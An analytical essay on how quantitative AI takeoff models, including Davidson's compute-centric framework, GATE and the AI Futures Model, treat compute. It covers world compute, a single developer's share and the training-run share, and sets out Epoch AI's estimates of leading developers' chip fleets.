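# How Published AI Takeoff Models Treat One Developer's Share of World Compute

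## How compute enters a model of AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that can do part of the world's important work to AI that far surpasses people at nearly all of it. A handful of researchers have built quantitative models to estimate how long this will take. The main ones are the framework in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023); *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI; the forecasts behind the scenario AI 2027; the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which succeeded those forecasts; and papers on a "software intelligence explosion" from the research organisation Forethought. Each needs a figure for compute, the processing power of AI chips, or at least an assumption about how compute changes. Some count every AI chip in the world, some count only one leading company's chips, and some never state an amount.

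A takeoff model has a starting level of AI capability, an end level, and a rule for how fast AI moves from one to the other. Its output is a takeoff duration, the calendar time between the two levels. Davidson measures from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate 100%. He calls the 20% fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could take AI past 5%, and by 50% it might already be transforming the world. The AI Futures Project's model can measure from an "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. The project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the two models use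 different start and end levels, they could produce the same takeoff duration without agreeing on how fast AI will progress.

The simplest way to estimate how long takeoff lasts is to divide the required increase in training input by its yearly growth, with both measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times (four OOMs) as much training input as AI able to do 20% of them. If human investment alone raises the input by about half an OOM a year, takeoff lasts about eight years. The full models are more complicated mainly because the growth rate changes as AI starts to do some of the research that improves AI.

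### Compute and effective compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and many estimates convert other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e). The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. For example, 100,000 H100s running continuously for four months would perform roughly 10^27 FLOP.

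A developer can use its chips for training, research, or serving users, which is called inference. Training produces the model that the company releases. Research includes running experiments, generating synthetic data, and, increasingly, running AI systems that do research themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between inference and the other two uses combined. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training run's share of research and training compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The final run's share of the FLOP performed is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than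 a final run does.

Software matters as well as chips. A new algorithm that reaches the same capability with half the training FLOP helps a developer as much as doubling its hardware. Effective compute combines both gains in one measure. It is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, S, which equals 1 at some base date. When S is 10, one FLOP achieves as much as ten FLOP did at the base date.

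Estimates of how fast S grows vary widely. Davidson assumed that it doubles every two and a half years, a deliberately conservative figure. The studies behind *GATE* estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every three to four months, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

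The last of these also raises a problem for the concept itself. Multiplying S by compute makes sense only if a software improvement is worth the same factor at every scale, and some improvements are not. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. These experiments were tiny by industry standards, so they are weak evidence about large runs. But if the pattern holds, a company with larger training runs gains more from the same improvement, and S depends partly on whose compute it multiplies.

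### The growth law

For the speed of software progress, most of these models rely on some version of an equation from the economics of research, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

g = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The left side, g, is the growth rate of software efficiency. R is research input, the amount of research going on at a given time. The parallelisation exponent, λ, sets how much extra research raises g. With λ at 0.5, doubling R raises g by about 41%, and increasing R tenfold slightly more than triples it. The growth rate rises proportionally less than R because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and wait for each other's results.

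S also appears on the right because past progress affects future progress. The exponent β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With β at 1 and R held constant, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as long as the one before. With β at 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a permanent doubling of research effort (with λ at 1) permanently doubles the growth rate. The AI Futures Project found that it had inadvertently assumed β was 0 in its earlier timelines model for AI 2027. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems help research moved the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

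If R grows at a steady rate, g settles at λ/β times that rate. Davidson's fit to historical data gives 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research spending, so his forecast of 25% annual growth in spending implies 31% annual growth in software.

Suppose AI does the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling S lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to S, and the law becomes g = c · S^(λ−β), where c is a new constant. If λ is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating without new hardware, which is called a software intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller, progress slows. Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1.

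The inputs to R differ between models. *GATE* uses money spent on research and development. Davidson combines human labour, AI labour and the physical compute available for experiments. The AI Futures Project models a single leading project, using its labour, its experiment compute and the quality of its researchers' judgement about which experiments to run. Experiments need their own compute because many ideas that look good in a small model stop working in a large one, and the only way to find out which ones is to test them in a large model.

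The remaining term, c, is a constant with no meaning of its own. Modellers choose it so that the law reproduces past progress, a step called calibration. Suppose two modellers agree that λ is 0.5 and agree on last year's growth rate, but one enters R as 10, counting a single firm, and the other enters 100, counting the world. The second modeller's c will be about 3.2 times smaller, and the two equations will give identical forecasts for as long as both versions of R grow by the same percentage. Because calibration adjusts c to offset the level of R, only R's growth affects the forecast, which is why some models don't state an amount of compute.

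### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

An invented example shows how the candidates differ. Suppose the world's AI chips total 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e), and one developer uses 1 million H100e, owned or rented. It uses 500,000 to serve customers, 400,000 for research, and 100,000 for its final training run, which is the largest in the world.

| Quantity | Amount in the example | Fraction of the world total |
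|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | 10 million H100e | 100% |
| One developer's compute | 1 million H100e | 10% (the developer's share) |
| The largest training run | 100,000 H100e | 1% (the training-run share) |
| An unstated amount | "doubles every year" | none given |

The 10% figure is realistic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world total at 10% or somewhat more. The 1% figure, for the final training run, measures something different and can move in the opposite direction. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives the company's spending on research and development compute as about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Using the final run as a proxy for the company's total compute would therefore wrongly suggest that the total was shrinking.

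The takeoff model behind AI 2027 starts with an estimate of how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divides that time by a multiplier for the help that AI gives. The calculation assumes that compute does not grow, but it does not state the amount of compute or include a chip count.

A modeller who works only in growth rates still has to choose between the growth of the world's compute and that of the developer's. Suppose that over the next year the world total in the example doubles to 20 million H100e while the developer's share rises from 10% to 20%. The developer's compute then quadruples.

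### One pooled developer or several rivals

Davidson's framework and *GATE* both model a whole economy. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of Davidson's simulation, divides the economy's labour, capital and effective compute among three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. In *GATE*, a single "social planner" splits society's compute between training and running AI systems to maximise the long-run consumption of a representative household. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of the model because it assumes coordinated investment, whereas real laboratories compete.

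In such a model, the world behaves as if it had one developer. All software research adds to a single variable, S, every finding reaches everyone at once, and the planner can use any fraction of the world's chips for a single training run. In reality, firms keep their research secret from each other, so five laboratories may each run the same failed experiment and together use five times the compute needed to learn its result.

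The growth law gives a rough estimate of how much pooling R matters. If five firms split R equally and share nothing, and c stays the same, software at each firm grows at 45% of the pooled rate when λ is 0.5 and at 20% when λ is 1.

That is an upper bound on the error, and probably a loose one, for two reasons. First, firms learn from each other. Denain and Wu mention publications, rumours, training on the outputs of a rival's model, and knowing that something is possible. They reasoned that a company behind the frontier should be able to skip experiments and so use a larger share of its research and development compute for final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence for the size of these spillovers is thin. Second, modellers fit c to historical progress that also came from rival firms duplicating each other's work, so the constant already includes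 some of the waste. The pooled version is inaccurate mainly if concentration changes during takeoff, for instance because one company pulls ahead and buys most of the new chips.

Neither reason applies to training runs. Ideas can leak from one company to another, but a chip in use for one company's training run cannot be used for a rival's at the same time. A developer with 10% of the world's compute cannot carry out a run that needs 30% of it unless it rents or buys more. For training, a tenfold error in compute produces a tenfold error in effective compute, because no exponent reduces it. But a constant error delays reaching both the start level and the end level, so it may change the dates of a takeoff much more than its duration.

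### Where the world total is the right input

Some quantities in these models are measured across the whole economy. Davidson's end level requires an AI capable of every cognitive task and enough chips to run as many copies as it would take to replace everyone now doing those tasks. *GATE* has a similar quantity, "digital workers", which is the compute available for running AI on a task divided by the compute needed to do one worker's worth of that task. Chips count toward both quantities no matter who owns them, so AI workers at a hospital or a bank can run on hardware that no leading AI developer has ever used.

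The two counts are far apart in the invented example. Davidson's best guess is that an AI with the abilities of a human professional would need about 10^16 FLOP per second, or ten H100s, with 2020 algorithms. Suppose better software has since cut that a hundredfold, so one H100 can run ten workers. The world's 10 million H100e could then run 100 million AI workers. The developer's 400,000 research chips could run 4 million AI researchers, but fewer in practice because experiments also need chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company automating its research would use 5–10% of its compute to run the AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

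The world figure of 100 million is relevant to estimating when AI could replace the world's cognitive labour. The relevant number for how fast one company's software improves is at most 4 million, so a modeller who put the world figure into R would overstate the company's AI research staff at least 25-fold. Using the developer's total compute would also overstate it, though by less, because the 500,000 H100e that answer customers' requests are part of the economy's supply of AI workers and add nothing directly to R.

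## How much of the world's AI compute one developer uses

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that this was 10–15% of the AI compute then operating worldwide. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity year by year, so its share is the natural starting point for modeling a single developer. Both OpenAI's compute and the world total are estimates, and either could be wrong by a fair margin.

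### Chips sold and chips running

Estimates of the world's AI compute start with chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how the group adds up the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. The group uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and press reports. By the end of 2025 the total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which Nvidia's chips made up over 13 million.

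Epoch AI converts other chips into H100e by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). These figures are specifications rather than measured performance, so two fleets with the same H100e may do different amounts of work.

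Some of the 20 million H100e were not yet running at the end of 2025. Even a short installation delay makes a large difference because sales have grown so quickly. Chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 made up about a fifth of all the AI compute ever sold. If chips take one quarter to install, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of the year, and OpenAI's share was about 11%. If they take two quarters, about 12 million were operating, and its share was about 14%.

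There is little direct evidence on which delay is right. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning money from new hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, which favours the higher total. But Nvidia can book a sale before a cloud company has the chip, for instance when it sells to a server manufacturer, and overheating racks delayed many of its newest systems for months in early 2025. Using one typical delay for every chip also undercounts the chips that are running if some sit in storage for a year while others go straight into use.

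### From gigawatts to H100 equivalents

OpenAI disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, not a number of chips. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in late 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026) explains how the group converted these figures into H100 equivalents (H100e).

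The conversion depends on the mix of chips, because newer chips do more computation per watt. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so one megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, or about 1,210 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have supported 1.3 million H100e if all of it had gone to H100s, or 2.3 million if all of it had gone to GB200s.

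Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. If H100s account for 60% of the power needed by all the chips Nvidia sold in a year, Epoch AI counts 60% of OpenAI's new megawatts as H100s. OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year contracts, so the chips from earlier years stay in the total.

Epoch AI then ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. OpenAI rounded its power figures, so each could be off by up to 50 megawatts. It also didn't say whether they cover only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they cover only computing equipment, partly because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems too few. The median result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval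 of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

As a check, Epoch AI made a second estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The 2025 total understates the December rate of spending because OpenAI's fleet grew throughout the year. If spending grew smoothly, the December rate was about $24 billion a year. Dividing that rate by the rental price of an H100e gives the size of the fleet. Epoch AI's version of this calculation gives a median of 1.64 million H100e and an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, very close to the estimate from power.

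The two methods agree less well about 2024. The spending method gives 506,000 H100e for the end of that year, and the power method gives 384,000. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 3.2-fold during 2025 by the spending method and 4.5-fold by the power method. The intervals overlap, and Epoch AI prefers the power method because it is based on OpenAI's own disclosures. But if a model's calibration cancels out the level of compute, its forecast depends on the growth rate, which is less certain here than the level.

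Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that the power figures probably leave out. Epoch AI's high estimate is that including these chips would add about 25% to OpenAI's total, raising it to 2.2 million H100e and its share to 14–18%. Excluding them makes sense for a takeoff model because OpenAI probably cannot switch Microsoft's chips from serving customers to research. Anthropic's total does include similar chips at its cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for them. They made up roughly 10% of its compute in 2025.

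### The other large developers

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. The last column shows each developer's share, calculated by dividing its median estimate by 16 million H100e, the world total with a one-quarter delay.

| Developer | Compute at end of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
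| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together account for 22% of the total in the table, or 30% if only 12 million H100e were operating. Both figures fit the 20–30% that Epoch AI gave in May. Adding Google and Meta brings the share to 38%. The longer delay would raise that to about half, but this is an overestimate because fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would also be running. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute therefore looks sound. The rest probably went to smaller language-model companies, people running models that anyone can download, and AI for other purposes, such as video, biology and selecting the posts and adverts people see.

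Google DeepMind's figure is much less certain than OpenAI's. Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but DeepMind uses only part of this. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half still counts as DeepMind's because it runs Gemini, DeepMind's language model, for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Google probably had 3.4 million H100e running, so DeepMind's share would be 1.58 million.

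Other evidence points to a larger share. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If that is right, adding the chips that serve Gemini to the public could bring DeepMind's share above half, which would leave little or nothing for Google's other internal uses. Epoch AI considers any share from a third to two-thirds plausible.

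Meta similarly splits its compute between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and adverts. Epoch AI assumes that the lab gets about half, based on SemiAnalysis's figures and analysts' remarks on a podcast, and calls its range "pretty rough". Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, including chips not yet running, so even a generous split would probably leave its lab with less compute than OpenAI.

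### What changed in 2026

There is no comparable set of shares for 2026 yet. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the group last updated its figures on chip users on 9 September, and the newest are still for December 2025. The evidence for 2026 comes mostly from spending.

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, testified that the company's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, because a dollar usually buys more compute each year. That gain in compute per dollar may have been smaller than usual this time, since chip rental prices had risen by about 30% by May. World capacity grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI's share has therefore probably risen, though nobody has measured by how much. For example, if a developer's compute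 quadruples in a year while the world's triples, its share rises by a third.

Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's annual growth at fourfold and OpenAI's at threefold, and Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and in the first half of the year its main Amazon campus grew by about 200,000 H100 equivalents. It has also arranged to lease more than 1 GW of Google's chips, which had begun to arrive by August, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

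OpenAI probably still has more compute than Anthropic. Its $50 billion for the year averages $12.5 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic spent in the third quarter. Anthropic also spent $5 billion of its third-quarter total on short-term capacity, at much higher prices than under its multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The gap may not last, because some outside forecasters expect both companies to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

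It is unclear whether OpenAI is still the largest user overall, because Google DeepMind may use more. Estimates for the two were already too close to rank them at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than either developer's estimated total at the end of 2025. Some of those chips were for outside customers such as Anthropic, and Google expected just over half of its compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Even so, a modest change in how Google divides the rest could put DeepMind first.

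### Low, central and high values for one developer's share

For a comparison of takeoff models, 12% is a reasonable central value for the largest developer's share of world AI compute, with 6% as a low value and 20% as a high one. The central value is the median estimate for OpenAI, 1.74 million H100e, divided by 14 million, the midpoint between the two operating totals. It includes all of OpenAI's compute, about half of which (900,000 H100e) went to research and training, so a takeoff model that counts only those uses should start from about 6%.

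Dividing the bottom of OpenAI's interval, 1.25 million H100e, by all 20 million H100e sold also gives the low value. That is probably too low for OpenAI at the end of 2025, because the 20 million includes chips that nobody had installed yet. The low value better fits Meta's lab, which had about 6% of the operating total at that date, or OpenAI a year earlier, when it had about 6% of all chips sold. The world total was then roughly a third as large.

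Dividing the top of the interval, 2.19 million, by the lower operating total of 12 million gives 18%. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile, because a long installation delay would shrink the world total but also leave OpenAI with fewer of the newest chips and so fewer H100e. A 20% share is therefore unlikely for the end of 2025 unless Microsoft's chips count as OpenAI's. It is more plausible for late 2026 or 2027, given how fast the leading developers have been adding compute, and it is the top of the 15–20% range that AI 2027 projects for the largest two or three companies.

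## World compute and the training-run share in the compute-centric framework

The simulation behind Davidson's framework is called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran it on 10,000 sets of parameter values, as described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the model, AI capabilities depend on the largest training run in the world, whoever carries it out. In the best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once a run reaches 10^32 effective FLOP, and all of them at 10^36. An effective FLOP does as much as one FLOP did with 2020 algorithms.

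The gap between those two runs is four OOMs, though the evidence for that figure is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which suggests about five OOMs. Evidence from brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% bigger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, and extrapolating this (he says "heroically") to a brain ten times the size gives one or two OOMs. He considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

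Four quantities multiply together to give the effective compute of the largest run:

E = S · H · D · F

S is software efficiency, H is the number of FLOP per dollar, D is world spending on FLOP, and F is the training-run share, so D times F is the spending on the largest run. That spending can grow because the world buys more chips or because the largest run uses a larger fraction of them, but only the first requires building more chip factories.

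### How far the share can rise

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* starts from Drew Lohn's estimate of how many FLOP the world's chips could perform in a year if they ran non-stop at full speed. Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spent ten hours on the estimate. Discrete graphics processors, which include AI chips, came to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding the weaker processors in phones and other devices brought the total to about 2 × 10^29. The largest known training run in July 2022 used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so F was somewhere between one part in 10,000 and one part in 100,000. Davidson thinks the world totals could easily be wrong by an order of magnitude.

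He put the realistic maximum for F, the largest training run's share of world compute, at about 10%, for example a run that uses 30% of the world's compute for four months. That left F three to four orders of magnitude of room to grow. He expected F to use up most of that room before 2030, because spending on the largest run would rise about 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's spending on chips would rise only about fivefold. F would then be 80 times higher, with one to two orders of magnitude left.

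After 2030, F stays constant in the model until the world "wakes up", meaning that governments, investors and technology companies grasp how much advanced AI could be worth. Davidson sets this at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, well before takeoff begins at 20%. F then grows about threefold a year until it reaches the cap. The world's stock of chips grows much more slowly, with D doubling only about every three years. Davidson bases this guess on the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the time needed to build a chip factory, and munitions production during the Second World War.

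The threefold figure is a guess. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the fraction of AI chips used in the largest training run rose about tenfold every 18 months between 2012 and 2018. Davidson expected slower growth in future because splitting one run across many more chips is a hard engineering problem. He settled on tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year, but could also imagine a hundredfold in one year or tenfold in four.

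The 10% cap is high for a single company. A developer with 12% of the world's compute, the central value for the largest developer today, could reach it only by using its entire fleet for one run for ten months of the year. That would leave almost nothing for customers or experiments during those months, a constraint the model does not include.

### From eight years to three

Davidson's simplest calculation counts only rising human investment and leaves out AI's help with research. The table shows how fast each quantity grows after the world wakes up to AI's potential, in yearly multiples converted from his continuous growth rates.

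| Quantity | Growth in a year | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency (S) | 1.36-fold | 0.13 |
| FLOP per dollar (H) | 1.26-fold at first, faster later | 0.10 |
| World spending on FLOP (D) | 1.25-fold | 0.10 |
| Training-run share (F) | 2.1-fold, until the cap | 0.33 |

The four quantities together grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first. Once F reaches its cap, only the other three grow, at a combined rate of about 0.4 OOMs a year, allowing for some acceleration in H. If F has one OOM of room, the others must supply the remaining three OOMs, which takes 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 years (Davidson rounds this to eight). With no room in F, takeoff would last ten years, so an extra OOM of room shortens takeoff by up to two and a half years.

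The table has F growing 2.1-fold a year rather than threefold because the published figures disagree. The summary gives threefold growth alongside a rate of 72%, but under its own convention of continuous growth, 72% is only a doubling. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives 110%, which is threefold, in one passage and 75% in the totals. The choice of rate doesn't change the eight-year result, because F gains its one OOM within about three years at either rate and the other factors take longer. It could matter a good deal for a very short takeoff.

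The Full Takeoff Model includes details that the simple calculation leaves out. For example, a new chip design takes time to reach production, and a sudden increase in research spending takes years to show up in cumulative research, which drives progress in the model. With these details but no AI automation, takeoff in the best-guess scenario lasts about 12 years. Including automation shortens it to about five years.

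Automation has this effect because a bigger training run lets AI do more of the research on software and chips, which makes the next run bigger still. Most of the acceleration comes late. In Davidson's simulations, the median time for software efficiency to double is 2.4 years when full automation is five years away and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, when it is one year away.

The headline takeoff duration of about three years comes from the Monte Carlo analysis, in which Epoch AI drew each parameter at random from a range. Davidson discarded draws which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, since it couldn't. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff to about four years. The estimate falls from four years to three because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, in which case AI is already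 doing much of the research when takeoff begins.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| AI research tasks only | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| All cognitive tasks, lower training requirement | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

All three rows leave out simulations in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100. Takeoff is longer for AI research tasks, which cover both software and chips, because it starts earlier. AI can do 20% of these tasks before it can do 20% of all tasks, when progress is still comparatively slow.

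In the last row, the median requirement for full automation is about 10^31 effective FLOP instead of 10^36. The lower requirement also moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. Davidson's own distribution has the same three-year median as the simulation's but is wider, with a 10th percentile of 0.3 years and a 90th of 20 years. He gives more weight to sudden jumps in capability, which the model cannot produce, and to delays in deploying AI, which it leaves out.

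### Takeoffs of less than a year

The training-run share matters most to the shortest takeoffs. Davidson found that most takeoffs of under a year combined a small gap with a lot of room for F to rise. In many of them, AI was already doing a significant part of AI research at the start. In an earlier post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he wrote that using a larger fraction of the world's chips "plays a central role" in these takeoffs of under a year.

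Suppose the gap is two orders of magnitude (OOMs) and F, the largest training run's share of world compute, has room to grow by two OOMs. If F rises a hundredfold in a year, the fastest rate Davidson could imagine, the largest run crosses the whole gap in that time even if software and chips don't improve. If F instead triples each year, all four quantities together grow by about 0.8 OOMs a year, and crossing the gap takes two and a half years. At that rate, a takeoff of under a year requires either a gap of less than one OOM or a large speedup from AI. The post estimates that AI able to automate 20% of AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and that AI able to automate 40% would speed it up about 1.8-fold.

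None of this requires a sudden leap in what AI can do for a given amount of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but rises continuously.

A small gap and a lot of room also tend to occur together. If full automation needs relatively little training compute, AI reaches the 20% level early, when the largest run still uses a tiny fraction of the world's chips. The gap must also be small, because it can't exceed the distance from today's largest run to the final one. Davidson ranks the training requirement first among the parameters that affect takeoff speed, and F isn't in the top seven. But some of the training requirement's effect comes through F, so the ranking probably understates how much the share matters.

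The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an example of how such a takeoff might happen. One big actor could make a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's chip output and use the chips for a training run 100 times larger than any before. Developers could rule this out by scaling up their training runs early, before AI becomes very capable, which would leave little room for a sudden jump later. Davidson stops short of recommending this, because larger runs might themselves alert investors to AI's potential, bringing advanced AI forward by many years and leaving less time for safety research.

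### Research pooled across the world

World compute enters the model a second time through research. In the simplest version of the *Takeoff speeds report*'s equation, research input is

R = L^(1−a) · C^a

where L is the number of people working on AI software anywhere in the world, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and a is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. When a is zero, only people count. When a is one, only compute does. If C grows at 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of R, about as much as Davidson expects from higher human investment. The full simulation uses a stricter equation, in which the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the total more. It also reserves a fixed fraction of software research for experiments, which extra AI researchers cannot replace.

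C is a fraction of the world's compute that starts close to zero and rises quickly to a cap after the world wakes up to AI's potential. The cap is about 20% in Davidson's summary and 10% in the full report. Calibrating the model to historical data cancels out a constant level of research input, but it can't cancel out the cap, because almost all of the increase happens after the period the data cover. At the model's default parallelisation exponent of 0.7, a cap of 20% instead of 10% would make software progress up to 1.6 times as fast once AI does all the research.

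The number of human researchers shows how little a constant level can matter. The simulation starts with 1.6 million people doing software research in 2022, which Davidson acknowledges in the *Takeoff speeds report* is 10 to 100 times too many. The figure comes from multiplying the world's population by the fraction of world output spent on this research, as if AI researchers earned average wages. Elsewhere, he assumes 20,000 high-quality researchers, or 20 times the staff of DeepMind. He says the inflated number makes little difference because the size of the largest training run is usually what delays automation, and there is nearly always enough compute to replace the people.

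A rough calculation in the same report is closer to a single developer's position. It assumes that a developer trains an AI able to do every cognitive task, using 10^32 effective FLOP over four months, then uses a tenth of the same chips for software research. If each AI researcher needs 10^16 effective FLOP per second, those chips can run 100 million AI researchers. Doubling software efficiency at that stage might take 4 million researcher-years, so the first doubling would take at most a month. If the training run had used 30% of the world's chips, the tenth used for research would be 3% of the world total, well below the simulation's 10% or 20%.

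The simulation includes a largest training run but doesn't assign it to any developer. Davidson gives concentration of power as a reason to care about takeoff speed, since a fast takeoff leaves rivals less time to catch up. But because the simulation has no rival developers, it can't show how far ahead the leader would be, or whether the leader could get enough chips for the run that completes takeoff.

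### Parameter values that do not match

Several other values also differ between the published versions of the model. The 3% in the table below comes from a note in the copy of the summary on the older website of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published Davidson's work. The website's median comes from the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, and the rest are from the summary and the full report.

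| Parameter or result | One value | Another value |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could automate when the world wakes up | 6% (summary) | 3% (note to the summary) |
| World compute running AI software researchers, at most | 20% (summary) | 10% (full report) |
| Hardware research spending, at most | 1% of world output (summary) | 3% (full report) |
| 90th percentile of takeoff duration | 12.5 years (summary, table) | 11 years (summary, text) |
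| Median takeoff duration | 2.9 years (summary) | 3.6 years (model website) |

The two wake-up values probably make little difference to takeoff duration, since the world wakes up before takeoff begins in either case. The medians are further apart. The website also gives a later median date for full automation, 2045 rather than 2043, so its results presumably come from a different version of the parameters or the code. "About three years" fairly describes the summary's result, but the figure has moved by eight months without any change in the basic argument.

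### Objections to pooling and to the investment assumptions

The *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* proposes a much lower parallelisation exponent, arguing that secrecy between rival companies and countries would waste much more research effort than Davidson allows, and that a boom would bring in investors who couldn't tell good projects from bad ones. Moving the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the best-guess settings. At 0.1, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only 7%, compared with 62% at 0.7.

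Davidson replied that a boom also attracts new talent, and the critic agreed that this would help. A commenter raised an objection that seems stronger to me.

Many industries have secretive rivals and badly informed investors, so these problems can't justify an unusually low exponent for AI unless they are worse in AI than elsewhere. The critic conceded most of this but still expected more hype, and so more waste, around AI. The same commenter noted that using AI to make each researcher twice as fast is different from doubling the number of researchers, and needn't cause the same duplication of work.

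The five-year delay also assumes that only the exponent changes. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that historical data determine only the product of the exponent and the returns to research. A model with a lower exponent therefore needs higher returns to research to reproduce past progress. That correction would probably remove much of the delay, but some would remain, because a lower exponent also makes software respond more slowly when research spending speeds up.

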